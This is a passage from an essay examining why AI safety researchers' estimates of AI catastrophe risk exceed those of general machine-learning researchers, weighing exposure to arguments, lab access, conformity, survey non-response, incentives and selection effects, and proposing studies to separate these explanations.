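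The Summit and ML survey means differ by about 18 points, far more than either of these changes. A paragraph or an evening gives people much less exposure to the arguments than a career does, but even months of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament hardly moved either side. The reversal also suggests that the effect of knowing the arguments depends on which ones a person has encountered. Someone who has spent five years reading about AI risk has probably read many more arguments for it than against it.

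General ML researchers may also doubt that AI systems will try to gain power, a step that many arguments for AI takeover depend on. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent rated less than 50% likely. If studying the case for this trait would change ML researchers' answer, their unfamiliarity with it explains part of the gap; otherwise, they simply disagree.

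### Access to unreleased models

Frontier lab staff can see models and internal results that outsiders can't, but the 2021 survey suggests that this access was not the main reason for high estimates. If it were, lab staff should have been more worried than safety researchers elsewhere. Instead, MIRI, which did not train frontier models, had the highest average estimate, and OpenAI had the lowest. Models were much weaker then, though, so we can't infer much from the survey about the effect of what lab staff have seen since.

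The public statements of September 2026 do not rely heavily on secret evidence either. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon were both more worried about future systems than about current models, for reasons that outsiders can assess.

Inside knowledge probably has more influence on when people expect powerful AI. But an earlier date for AGI raises a person's risk estimate only if they already think AGI is dangerous, and respondents' AGI dates and risk estimates were only weakly related in the Summit survey.

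### Influence among colleagues

Staff at the same organisation often give similar figures, as MIRI's did in 2021. Colleagues may have persuaded one another, or MIRI may have hired people who already agreed. One survey is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Conformity alone would not raise a group's average estimate. If ten colleagues each move halfway towards the average, their answers become more alike, but the average stays the same. It rises only if people give more weight to their most worried colleagues than to their calmest ones, or if calm people leave.

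Strong conformity should also narrow the range of answers. The standard deviation was 24 points at the Summit and 23 points among general ML researchers, so the Summit's guests disagreed about as much as the wider field did. Answers can vary more around a mean of 34% than around one of 16%, which may hide some conformity, but the guests don't appear to have converged on one figure.

Social pressure may also have effects that are harder to measure. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, a sceptic describes meeting people in the AI risk community. The writer found them friendly and sincere, but felt that true believers at conferences treated doubt as a failure of imagination, a lack of technical knowledge or even a lack of empathy. Sceptics who feel this way may stop attending, and the next survey would then miss them.

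Colleagues' views may also influence the estimates of general ML researchers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far others' concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A young researcher in a department where most people hold this view has a reason to keep a high estimate quiet, or to doubt it.

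### Who answers, and what they are asked

The Summit survey has no published response rate, but the 2021 survey shows how much non-response could affect the results. Of the 117 people Bensinger contacted, 73 never replied. If all of them, and the one respondent who gave only ranges, had answered 10% on misalignment, the mean would have fallen from 40% to 21%, almost the same as the general ML researchers' mean on the 2022 control question. Non-response could therefore explain the whole gap in means between those two surveys, but only if the people who didn't reply would have given far lower estimates than those who did.

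A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suspected a milder selection effect in the AI Impacts survey. If worried ML researchers were more likely to reply, the true gap is larger than the published one.

Wording affects the size of the gap more than its direction. Conjecture's staff gave far higher figures than AI Impacts' respondents on almost identical questions. But some of the Summit's high figures may include kinds of disempowerment that those respondents did not fear. PulseAugur reports that estimates in AI Impacts' polls of the public also differed according to whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons.

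### Money and reputation

Safety researchers and ML researchers both have a motive to stay near the figure they started with. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was one in a thousand might find it harder to get a grant, and might have to admit that years of work had mattered less than they hoped. An ML researcher who concluded that it was 50% would have to ask whether to continue their own work.

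Lab employees have mixed incentives. Their shares could lose value if fear of extinction led governments to restrict AI, but could gain value if that fear made the products seem powerful. The suspicion that the warnings are marketing is more plausible for executives than for researchers.

Concern for reputation can also raise or lower the figures people give, since a high figure may earn respect at a meeting about AI risk but ridicule at an ordinary ML conference. In 2021, the 17 people who did not name an employer averaged 45% on misalignment, while those who did averaged a little under 40%. This may be because people give higher figures when nobody can connect the answer to their workplace, but the difference is small, and some of the 17 may have been MIRI staff.

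Critics have also questioned the motives of the people who run the surveys. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced how the survey framed existential risk. If the framing inflated ML researchers' answers, the real gap between their estimates and those of safety researchers may be wider than the published one. But the Summit's organisers belong to the same movement, so a similar bias could have raised both sets of answers.

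### Whether selection makes specialists' views worthless

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum essay, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most distorted by selection. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers, but few atheists would be persuaded by that majority. If nobody changed their mind after choosing the subject, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it.

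According to the essay, this can happen even if experts are neither biased nor foolish. If everyone is rational and shares the same values, but people come across different evidence by luck, those whose evidence suggests that AI is dangerous will see more value in studying the danger, so they will fill the field. A commenter objected that perfectly rational people who knew one another to be rational would end up agreeing, whatever evidence each started with. The reply was that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones, which real researchers can't do.

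The economist Philip Trammell describes a similar filter within the arguments themselves, in a passage reposted by Noosphere89 (2025) in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People who find the first step of a case weak stop listening, so only those it persuaded hear the second. If 1,000 people start listening to a ten-step case, and each step convinces nine in ten of those still listening, about 350 will accept the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is false, those 350 will notice that everyone who knows the whole case agrees with it, and that each sceptic got stuck on a step that nine in ten people find convincing.

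One reply is that people may join a field because its arguments are good. Someone who doubted that AI was dangerous, read the case that it was, couldn't rebut it and changed careers would look the same in a survey as someone who had feared AI since childhood. Selecting for people who hold a belief isn't a problem if evidence led them to it. A sound argument would also draw the people it convinced into the field, so this selection doesn't show that the argument is bad.

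Another reply is that the objections to the case for AI risk are often poor. The forum user Raemon at first did not accept the case, because a clever arguer might make a false conclusion sound convincing. Over about four years of reading the critics, Raemon came to think that many had not understood the main points, and this made the case more persuasive. Noosphere89 accepted that bad objections are some evidence for the case, but thought the filter so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence. The most capable critics may have dropped out early and never written a reply.

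A commenter on *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* pointed out that physicists reliably reach agreement once good evidence is available, whatever drew them to their specialism. Experiments can correct a field that began with too many believers. AI safety researchers run experiments on how models behave, but none that could show whether a 25% estimate of the risk of catastrophe is too high or too low, so the field's initial opinions may last longer.

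Selection is therefore a good reason not to treat the Summit's 25% as the view of neutral experts, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because the same calculation would apply whether the true figure were 1% or 60%. Changes of mind among people already in the field are more informative than the average estimate, since selection at entry can't explain them. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had come to think the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely, so working in the field does not increase concern about every scenario.

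### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to ask people for estimates before and after they enter the field. Suppose researchers put AI Impacts' general question to 5,000 new doctoral students in machine learning and repeated it five years later, by which time 2% of the students, or 100 people, had gone into safety work. If those 100 had averaged near 34% at the start, it would suggest that people who already gave high estimates were more likely to enter the field. A rise from about 16% to 34% would suggest that something after they joined had raised their estimates, provided the other students' estimates had not risen as much. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five points, small enough to tell 16% from 34%.

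Training programmes for safety researchers could run a quicker version. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline applicants by lottery, then survey those who got in and those who didn't a few years later. Both groups would have wanted to join, so a difference between them would show the effect of taking part. That effect could come from the arguments or from the people around them. Comparing people who studied the same material alone with people who studied it in a group would help to tell which.

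Other explanations need other comparisons:

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Lab staff and outside safety researchers, before and after a model's release | The gap narrows once outsiders can use the model |
| Calm people leave | Estimates of people who later quit the field and of those who stay | Leavers had lower estimates, or falling ones, before they quit |
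| Who answers surveys | Quick repliers and people who answer only after repeated reminders or a larger payment | Late repliers give clearly different figures |
| Question wording | The Summit and AI Impacts questions, assigned at random within one group | The same kind of people give different figures |
| Reputation | Anonymous and named answers, assigned at random | Figures change when colleagues can see them |

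The question-wording test would be the easiest to run. The Summit's organisers could give half the guests at their next event AI Impacts' hundred-year question.
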